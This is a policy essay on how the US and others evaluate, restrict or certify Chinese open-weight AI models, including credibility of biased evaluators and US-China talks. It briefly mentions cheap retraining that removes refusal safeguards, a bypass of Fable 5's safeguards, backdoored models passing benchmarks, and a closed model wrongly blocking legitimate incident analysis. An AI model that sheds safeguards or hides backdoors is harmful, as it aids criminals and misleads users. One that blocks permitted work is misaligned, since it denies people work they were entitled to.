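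The difficulty is who would write the standard and what it would contain. Remler wants the government to write it with American AI developers, who compete with the Chinese companies. In June he proposed guidelines only for models from "foreign adversary" developers. In August he extended the standard to every model, American or foreign, but it would measure, among other things, ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, a test American models will nearly always pass. Trade law offers little protection because it mostly leaves governments free to set conditions for their own purchases.

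Remler also wrote that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing. That claim is too strong for hijacking, since none of the published attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. It is more plausible for safeguards, but American open-weight models might fail on those too.

### The same test for every model

*Regulate, Don't Ban* would require every model to pass an assessment of its potential for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering any part of the American market. The government could withdraw a model if later testing found a flaw. The article argues that these dangers do not depend on a developer's nationality, so a test that is sufficient for American models is sufficient for Chinese ones. It calls treating only Chinese open-weight models as too risky "a smokescreen for protectionism". China would have little reason to object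 to the principle, because it already requires an assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, also argues for compulsory vetting and compares two ways to organise it. CAISI could decide which models are safe to release, but a president could interfere with its decisions. Alternatively, the government could license private auditors, but developers would pay them, which creates the same temptation to be lenient that Common Criteria laboratories face. Auditors also would not keep politics out under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, because they would report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model.

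Enforcement is the harder problem. As Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* acknowledges, compulsory reviews are ineffective unless the government can restrict the models that fail. It could order American cloud companies not to host a model that fails, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

The same test would also affect open and closed models differently. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a congressional report which says that retraining Z.ai's newest open-weight model, at an estimated cost of $4,400, cut the share of harmful requests it refused from roughly 95% to 3–6%. Probably no open-weight model, whether from Moonshot or OpenAI, would pass a test that required safeguards to survive such retraining, but a test that ignored retraining would approve models whose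 safeguards criminals could easily remove.

Testers could instead measure what an open-weight model can do with its safeguards removed, and set a limit on that. This would be fair in principle, because criminals would use the model that way. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so the limit would mostly exclude Chinese models, and the Chinese government would call it discriminatory.

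### Exclude by origin

The best reason to exclude models by origin is that a test may miss a backdoor. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a security company that found more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest website for downloading models. That figure covers uploads to the whole site, so it is a reason to check any download carefully but not evidence against Chinese developers in particular.

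The last step in Remler's plan is restriction. The Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese services. Remler gives two precedents. In 2024 the department banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could force the company to cooperate with spies and its software had deep access to customers' computers. In 2025 the department barred certain technology for internet-connected cars from suppliers subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Kaspersky is a good comparison for DeepSeek's app, which sends data to DeepSeek, but a poor one for downloaded weights, which give the developer no access to the user's computer.

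Neither precedent depended on how well the products did in tests. Remler wants tests to determine which models, developers and uses to restrict, and rightly argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. But he also counts the displacement of American open-source developers as a harm and wants the United States to "go on offense against China's AI developers", so allied officials could reasonably doubt that good test results would ever keep a Chinese model from being restricted.

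A ban would also take useful tools away from people who use them safely. *Regulate, Don't Ban* gives an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face. The website's staff tried to analyse the attack with an American closed model, but its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers.

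Two committees of the House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP, recommended a narrower exclusion on 20 November 2026. They proposed barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with few waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They wanted a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also recommended that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models and help build American open-weight ones.

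The committees found that the top American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. Building a better American model would give buyers more choice without excluding anyone. Adding a bar on Chinese models in contract work would also guarantee customers for the American model, as China's list of approved processors does for Chinese chip makers.

### The comparison with Huawei

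The committees' chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later paid billions to remove it. Companies adopt Chinese models for the same reasons, so the comparison is right on that point. Airbnb uses modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading website for downloading models over the previous year.

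Replacing a model, however, is usually much easier than replacing a base station. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning at least $5,000 in computing costs for each. It could move most of these uses to other models almost immediately, although one model embedded in a larger system might take six months to replace. Britain gave its phone companies more than seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment.

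The developer also has less power over a model once somebody has downloaded it. Huawei could send its customers updates, and often maintained their equipment. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, so Alibaba could not change them or switch them off if Beijing ordered it to. But a backdoor that Alibaba had put in before release would still be there, and Airbnb may want later versions, which could come with worse terms. Kimi K3's licence already requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

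Models are harder to trace than Huawei equipment, as the chairmen acknowledged. A base station stays in one place and has its maker's name on it, yet a House investigation still found gaps in the removal of Chinese telecoms risks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks*). Anyone can copy a model, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an outside developer recognised it. Removal is also harder to verify, because an inspector can see that a Huawei antenna is gone from a mast but cannot confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

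A rule against Chinese models must also define when an altered model stops being Chinese. Anysphere made Composer 2 by further training a Moonshot model, so its weights still contain Moonshot's work. The model that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's answers is a harder case, because it has none of DeepSeek's weights and did not pick up the censorship. If training on another model's answers determined origin, the Chinese models that Washington accuses of copying American ones would count as partly American.

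An exclusion order would work best on companies that know which models they use and report them honestly. A bill of materials would help those companies comply, but criminals would keep their copies.

### Government bans on DeepSeek

Governments have so far acted mostly as buyers and employers. In February 2025 South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers because they worried about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that American federal agencies and states began restricting it around the same time, and that two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from government devices.

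The widest American ban is an order from the Department of Homeland Security dated 24 July 2026, which the government made public only in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes its terms. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. An agency can request an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt essential work. The order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek.

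Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers over company data, and researchers had found serious flaws in its iPhone app. These are good reasons to keep officials off the app, but the order also covers products that run DeepSeek's weights on American servers, where these reasons do not apply. The department's only objection to the weights was that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is true of any model.

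The DHS order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems may have little practical effect. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports no public sign that any of the 102 agencies covered had been using DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that finding DeepSeek's weights inside other companies' products will be difficult. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", but China has not approved any American model for public use either, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*.

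### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The American government's most forceful action against an AI model in 2026 targeted an American company. On 12 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. The government quickly imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, but Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*.

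Officials released few details of the researchers' findings. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy that many security experts who had seen the findings thought the government had overreacted, because other models could do some of the same things. Sexton objected that no systematic evaluation had shown Fable 5 to be more dangerous than other models, and asked whether officials would have treated OpenAI's similarly capable GPT-5.5 the same way. The government was already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, so it was hard not to suspect a grudge. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

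A published threshold that applied to every developer would have helped in this case. Officials would have had to show that Fable 5 exceeded it, and Anthropic could have pointed to any other model that also did. Trump had signed an executive order on testing before release ten days earlier. The order set up a process for examining new models but gave officials no power to block one, so they used export controls.

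The government could make Fable 5 unavailable within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers that held the weights. It could not have done the same to Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. A power to withdraw unsafe models would therefore work best against closed models, and the leading closed models are American, even if Congress created the power with China in mind.

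## When an interested evaluator can be believed, and how to design for it

Whether officials ban a model, buy it or only publish its scores, somebody has to decide how far to trust tests by a government that wants its own companies to win. Suppose a company in Brazil thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese model is less secure than an American one, and then reads an American government report that reaches this conclusion. If p is the company's belief beforehand, t the chance that the evaluator would publish the finding if it were true, and f the chance that it would do so if it were false, the company's belief afterwards should be

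pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table applies the formula to invented rates.

| What the evaluator publishes | Chance if true | Chance if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The rival is less secure", from a slanted evaluator | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| "The rival is less secure", from a careful evaluator | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| An admission in the rival's favour | 50% | 2% | 96% |

The slanted and careful evaluators are equally good at finding real weaknesses and differ only in how often they report weaknesses that a model does not have. The admission is the most convincing statement because an evaluator has so little reason to make it falsely, even though the evaluator makes it only half the time when it is true.

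A slanted evaluator's finding also does little to settle disagreements. It would move a reader in Beijing who gave the claim a 20% chance to 28%, and a reader in Washington who gave it 80% to 86%. A careful evaluator's finding would move them to 70% and 97%.

Readers usually do not know which kind of evaluator made an accusation. If they consider both kinds equally likely, the accusation raises their belief from 50% to 73%. A careful evaluator that cannot prove it is careful therefore loses much of the benefit of its work.

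### Advice from biased experts

Economists have studied this problem since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed how much a biased expert can tell a listener who cannot check the advice. In the paper's best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, that number could stand for how dangerous a foreign model is. The buyer wants precautions that match the danger. The evaluator knows the danger but wants the buyer's precautions to exceed it by a small amount, b.

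If buyers believed exact figures, the evaluator would exaggerate all of them. Buyers would expect this and discount the figures, so the evaluator would exaggerate more. Only broad categories such as "low" and "high" can remain believable. The largest possible number of categories is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the evaluator can use three categories: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. Once b reaches 0.25, only one category remains, so the evaluator's advice is worthless.

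The categories are wider near the end of the scale that the evaluator prefers. When b is 0.05, a report of low danger narrows the truth to about 13% of the scale, but a report of high danger narrows it only to about 53%. So in this model too, buyers learn more from a report the evaluator would rather not make.

In the model, the expert faces no penalty for exaggerating and nobody can check the expert's claims. Neither assumption is quite true of a government laboratory, because other people can repeat some of its tests and its scientists have reputations to lose. An agency that wants to be believed can make its claims easier to check and increase the penalty for exaggerating.

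### Concessions in CAISI's reports

CAISI conceded that DeepSeek V4 Pro usually cost less to use than the American model it chose for comparison. It listed this among its three key findings and gave it a separate heading. It also showed its benchmark results beside the more flattering ones DeepSeek reported.

CAISI also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but this was not a concession. An agency funded partly because of Chinese competition loses nothing by calling the competitor strong. The finding about cost is better evidence of candour, because it weakens a reason for customers to buy American models.

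CAISI's concession is good evidence about the cost of V4 Pro, and it may also make CAISI somewhat more credible on security. Suppose readers think CAISI is equally likely to be careful or slanted, and that a careful evaluator would publish such a concession 50% of the time and a slanted one 10% of the time. The concession then raises the probability that CAISI is careful from 50% to 83%. If CAISI later reports that a rival is less secure, readers should be 84% confident that the report is right, compared with 73% without the concession.

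That gain would be smaller if slanted evaluators learned to add a few harmless concessions to make their accusations more persuasive. A concession is therefore more convincing the more it hurts the evaluator's side. Admitting that a model is cheap does less damage when the same report puts it eight months behind. American officials would find it much harder to report that a Chinese model resisted hijacking better than the best American one, and such a finding would be much more convincing.

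### Can any state rank its rival's products?

A sceptic could argue that no state can credibly evaluate AI models, though some steps in the argument are stronger than others. The sceptic would say that every state wants its own companies to win and can influence its evaluators, that outsiders cannot detect this influence, and that no neutral state is available to check. The sceptic would add that even honest scores do not produce a ranking until somebody decides how much each test counts.

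States have a stake in the result, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's boast about American dominance showed, but they also have a stake in knowing the truth. A government that underestimates how well a Chinese model can hack will prepare badly for attacks, and one that overestimates the security of an American model may lose its own data. Officials therefore have a reason to want accurate measurements, but not necessarily to publish them, since they can use the accurate version internally and release a slanted one.

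A stake in the result does not always distort an evaluator's findings. The British centre that Huawei funded still criticised the company severely, because its staff answered to British officials. CAISI's staff have less protection from the government that pays them. Even so, officials would find it much easier to slant a headline or the choice of tests than to falsify a score, because falsifying a score would require help from the scientists who ran the test, any of whom might tell a journalist.

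Critics can repeat tests of open-weight models on public benchmarks, so the claim that outsiders cannot detect a slant is the weakest part of the argument, at least for those tests. CAISI also published details that help critics repeat them, such as the standard software agent it used and the limit on how much text each model could process. Tests that use private benchmarks or closed models are much harder to check.

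Checking may also become harder. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University wrote in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. If that happens, CAISI will need Chinese companies' cooperation or a way to buy access, and independent researchers will have the same trouble checking Chinese models that they now have with American ones.

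No neutral state is available either. Most countries that can test advanced models are American allies, and nearly all of them hope to build their own AI industry. But readers do not need a neutral state if they have several evaluators with different interests. Suppose a European laboratory would call a Chinese model less secure 90% of the time if that were true and 30% of the time if it were false, perhaps because it would like Europeans to buy from Europe. If it agrees with the slanted American evaluator that the model is less secure, a reader's belief in that claim should rise from 61% to 83%. The second report adds this much only if the two laboratories could make different mistakes, and it adds very little if both run the same faulty test.

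The point about weights is a sound objection to an official overall ranking, but not to measurements that other people can repeat. No experiment can establish whether mathematics should count for a fifth of a model's score or a third, and better procedures cannot change that. But an evaluator can publish the separate scores and let each buyer decide what matters. A bank could then ignore hacking puzzles and look at resistance to hijacking.

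### Fixing the method in advance

An evaluator that runs many tests and publishes only some of them can make equal models look very different, even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a Chinese and an American model are equally good, so that each has an even chance of winning any one benchmark. If the evaluator names nine benchmarks in advance, the Chinese model will lose seven or more of them only about 9% of the time. If the evaluator runs 20 and then chooses nine to publish, about 94% of the time it can find a set in which the Chinese model loses at least seven.

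Naming the benchmarks in advance removes this doubt and has almost no drawbacks. CAISI says it did so for V4 Pro. Outsiders could confirm this if CAISI published a dated list of the benchmarks, settings, reference models and weights before each round. A fixed list would make it harder to respond to a new danger before the next round, but CAISI could still add a test late if it labelled it as a late addition.

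Listing the benchmarks in advance does not show that they were chosen fairly. One of the nine, FrontierScience, came from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 had the best score on it. That does not prove the benchmark favours OpenAI, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored higher on it than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. But DeepSeek could fairly ask for a say in choosing the benchmarks, or for one from a Chinese laboratory to balance FrontierScience.

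### Letting others see the tests

Readers may also doubt whether the evaluator ran the tests properly. Publishing the code lets others repeat the tests, and publishing transcripts lets them see what went wrong without rerunning anything. A transcript records what the model wrote, which tools it used and how the grader scored the result. Transcripts of the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3, for example, would have shown readers within minutes that the model was submitting nothing in most tasks.

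Publishing transcripts has other drawbacks. It reveals the tasks, so developers may train their models on them, deliberately or not. Transcripts of successful attacks may also contain working exploits. An evaluator could publish its mathematics and science transcripts and share its hacking transcripts only with trusted institutes abroad. Critics would then have to trust those institutes about the hacking results, but they would not have to rely on CAISI alone.

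When tasks are private, like those in CAISI's PortBench, the evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the task file before testing. This is a short string of characters computed from the file. It does not reveal the tasks, but practically any change to the file would produce a different hash. When the evaluator later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the tasks are the original ones. They can also check whether the grading rejected correct answers or favoured one company's style.

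With this method, nobody can use the tasks as a private benchmark after their release. That loss matters less because models improve so fast that a hard test may be too easy within a year or two. The delay before release is a bigger drawback, because if the tasks turn out to be faulty a year later, buyers will already have acted on the scores.

Researchers could avoid some of the wait if they could run models on the hidden tasks without seeing the tasks themselves. NIST is launching a programme that will give researchers a "sequestered testbed environment" for evaluation. If CAISI put PortBench on such a system and let foreign researchers use it, they could check whether its scores were reproducible, but they still could not judge whether the tasks were fair.

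### A right of reply

A developer knows better than anyone how to run its own model. CAISI could send DeepSeek or Z.ai its results two weeks before publication and print the company's response in the report. Z.ai would have recognised at once that the first Japanese score for GLM-5.3 was wrong, because its own figure was about 14 times higher.

CAISI already does part of this work by using the settings developers recommend and by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. A reply from DeepSeek would catch errors that reproducing one score does not reveal, such as errors in an agent that can use tools, and would show readers which results the company does not dispute. If DeepSeek accepted that its model was easy to hijack, that admission against its own interest would be stronger evidence than another American test.

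The main drawback is delay. Waiting two weeks for the developer's reply would miss the 72-hour deadline that Remler proposed for assessing Chinese models, though CAISI could publish preliminary results first and add the reply later. The company might also use the time to prepare a publicity campaign, but it could not alter weights that people had already downloaded. A Chinese company might refuse to answer an American agency, or its government might forbid it to. Offering the chance to reply would still help, because readers could no longer suspect CAISI of avoiding the developer's objections.

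### Equal reports and separate announcements

CAISI would remove the most obvious doubt by publishing the same kind of report on American models. It already ran three of them on nearly all the same benchmarks for its V4 Pro evaluation, so it could turn those results into separate capability reports with little new work. For security, the easiest place to start would be an open-weight American model such as gpt-oss, because CAISI could test it without the developer's permission or servers.

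The political risk is greater. An American company that disliked its report could stop sharing unreleased models, and foreign competitors would quote the report in their advertising. To reduce the pressure, CAISI could adopt a public rule that it reports on every model above a set level of capability or number of users, wherever the model was made. Officials would then have to break that rule to suppress a report, and nobody could read a published report as an attack on a particular company.

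Ministers could also take no part in announcing test results. An American rule on economic statistics, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, has long barred officials from commenting on figures such as the unemployment rate until some time after their release. A similar rule for AI tests would take little effort to adopt and would let journalists read the report before hearing a minister's version of it. Such a rule would have been useful in 2025, when Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results. It would not help if officials could still delay or rewrite the report.

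### The international network and joint exercises

All these measures make an American test easier to check, but somebody else has to check it. The natural candidates are the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its founders were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya but not China.

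The members have tested models together since the network's first meeting. According to the European Commission, they held exercises in San Francisco in November 2024 and in Paris in February 2025, and a third on AI agents that covered cybersecurity among other subjects. The members contributed expertise in testing and in different languages. They aimed to improve their methods more than to judge particular models, because small changes in a test's design can greatly change its results.

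That purpose limits what the exercises prove about any model, but it makes them useful for settling disputes between countries. If institutes in Tokyo and London run the same test on the same weights and get different scores, they can look for the cause before anyone draws a political conclusion. According to NIST, the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions. Critics can judge CAISI's reports against this list, which CAISI did not write alone.

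A joint report is weaker evidence than two separate ones. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, the British institute's participation made crude manipulation unlikely. But the partners had to agree on a text, so readers cannot tell whether either would have written something harsher or milder alone. Replication would be better if the second institute chose its own attacks and published before seeing the first one's results. That would cost more, since both would have to run the full assessment.

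The network's membership is also a problem, because a Chinese reader may attribute agreement among American allies to their alliance. Kenya and Singapore have less at stake in the rivalry, so their agreement would be more persuasive, provided their institutes ran their own tests.

### European trials of Chinese models

Two EU bodies are also testing Chinese models, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc (2026) relays in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, is comparing them with leading American and European systems and studying their capabilities, limitations and risks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing "a couple" of Chinese open-weight models.

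The JRC's study has two of the features discussed above. It evaluates models from all three places, instead of using the home models only for comparison. The JRC also runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access, so it owes them nothing. But a Commission official said that safety and security were not the study's main focus, so it may be a better check on CAISI's claims about capability than on its claims about hijacking.

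ENISA is better placed to compare security because it also has access to American models. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But like UK AISI, it could lose that access if it published a harsh report on an American model, a risk it doesn't run with Chinese open-weight models.

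European evaluators have interests too. Europe may have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which gives it a reason to find out which is safer. But it also has Mistral, a French company that says its Large 4 is the strongest open-weight model built outside China. In the same week as the news about the tests, Politico reported that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral for Chinese models. A finding that Chinese models were unsafe would help Mistral win such customers back, so European criticism of Chinese models deserves somewhat less weight and European praise for them deserves more.

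The European Commission also plans an EU evaluation capacity, due to start work in 2027, to strengthen independent assessment of AI capabilities and risks "globally". It will support the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI. That link could give it a power that CAISI lacks, because companies that want to sell in Europe have to deal with the regulator. The link could also expose the new body's results to the kind of bargaining that made European governments drop their plan to designate risky countries. The EU could gain much credibility by committing now to publish the new body's findings on every model it tests, including Mistral's.

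### Certifying countries instead of models

Another way to avoid having rivals judge each other's products is to judge how each country regulates its own. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that governments create an international organisation to set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions that enforce them. It would not certify individual companies or models. China's regulators would test Chinese models, American regulators would test American ones, and the organisation would check whether each country's regulators enforced the standards.

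The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization examines whether countries supervise their airlines properly, rather than inspecting every aircraft. Other countries can use its findings when they decide whose airlines may land.

Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them essential equipment such as advanced chips. Certification could require both measures. A country outside the system would then lose customers and suppliers, so even a government with little interest in safety would have a reason to join.

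The proposal removes the doubt about a rival's tests of a particular product, but other doubts remain. The organisation would need inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trusted. Regulators could be strict while the inspectors watched and lenient afterwards, a problem also faced by the experts who observe a foreign body's work under the Common Criteria arrangement. Even a country with excellent regulators could order one of its companies to plant a backdoor. Certification would be most useful against dangers that both governments want to prevent, such as models that help terrorists make biological weapons.

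Enforcement through trade would tempt members to vote for commercial reasons, because if failing a country's regulators meant barring its exports, its competitors would gain. The threat might also not be credible against the largest economies. Germany and Japan seem very unlikely to cut off American AI because an international body had found fault with the Commerce Department. And an import ban would do little to stop people from downloading free model weights.

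MacCarthy's proposal in Tech Policy Press handles downloads better. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test all models, American and Chinese, against those standards. The United States would require cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open-weight models had a certificate before hosting them. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one.

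This would be easier to start, since one country could do it alone. But a standard that only the United States enforced would not look neutral for long, especially if American companies supplied most of the experts who wrote it. The hardest part of the plan is finding a body that both governments would accept as neutral. Hosts would also need a way to recognise renamed copies of a model that had failed.

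### What the US-China talks allow

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the first official dialogue on AI safety between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue ended after the change of US president. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the dialogue was staffed, since diplomats and White House officials ran it without institutions that could test advanced models or had authority over them.

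The current AI talks between the US and China grew out of trade negotiations. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced an AI dialogue as a result of the summit, but Washington did not at first issue a matching statement. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

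China called its talks with the United States a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their descriptions differed more in substance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not mention testing before release. It also found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what either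 side should do after a warning.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. That goes beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it does not cover the testing of commercial models.

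An exchange of testing methods, if it happens, could remove some sources of error, though it would fall far short of mutual acceptance of results. Chinese institutes could tell CAISI how to run Chinese models, and both sides could agree on how to count a refusal or a successful hijacking. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher cited by EconoTimes, expects cooperation to start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

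Choosing the participants is a problem. CAISI has the most expertise in the American government, but Asia Society points out that its sometimes politicised assessments of Chinese models make it an awkward diplomatic partner. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025. So far, American officials have had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers.

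The two sides also disagree about access. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and people in Washington may take this as a request for American technology. CAISI can download the leading Chinese models, while China has no approved access to the leading American ones. The two governments could avoid the dispute at first by testing only open-weight models from both countries on the same tasks. Singapore or another third country could host the tests.

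Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants such knowledge to reach other countries or terrorists. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since April 2024, and China's AI safety framework lists misuse in all three fields. Cyberattacks are much harder to discuss while Chinese hackers are breaking into American infrastructure, but CAISI has found some of the largest gaps between American and Chinese models in hacking. The talks may therefore progress without making CAISI's comparisons any easier for China to accept.

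Holding the talks within trade negotiations risks exposing the evaluators to political pressure. A government that wants a tariff deal may prefer not to publish a harsh report the week before a summit, and may want to publish one quickly if the summit fails. Readers who expect an American bias against Chinese models could then no longer be sure which way the reports were biased. A fixed publication schedule would protect CAISI from both kinds of pressure, and the White House could adopt one without China's agreement.
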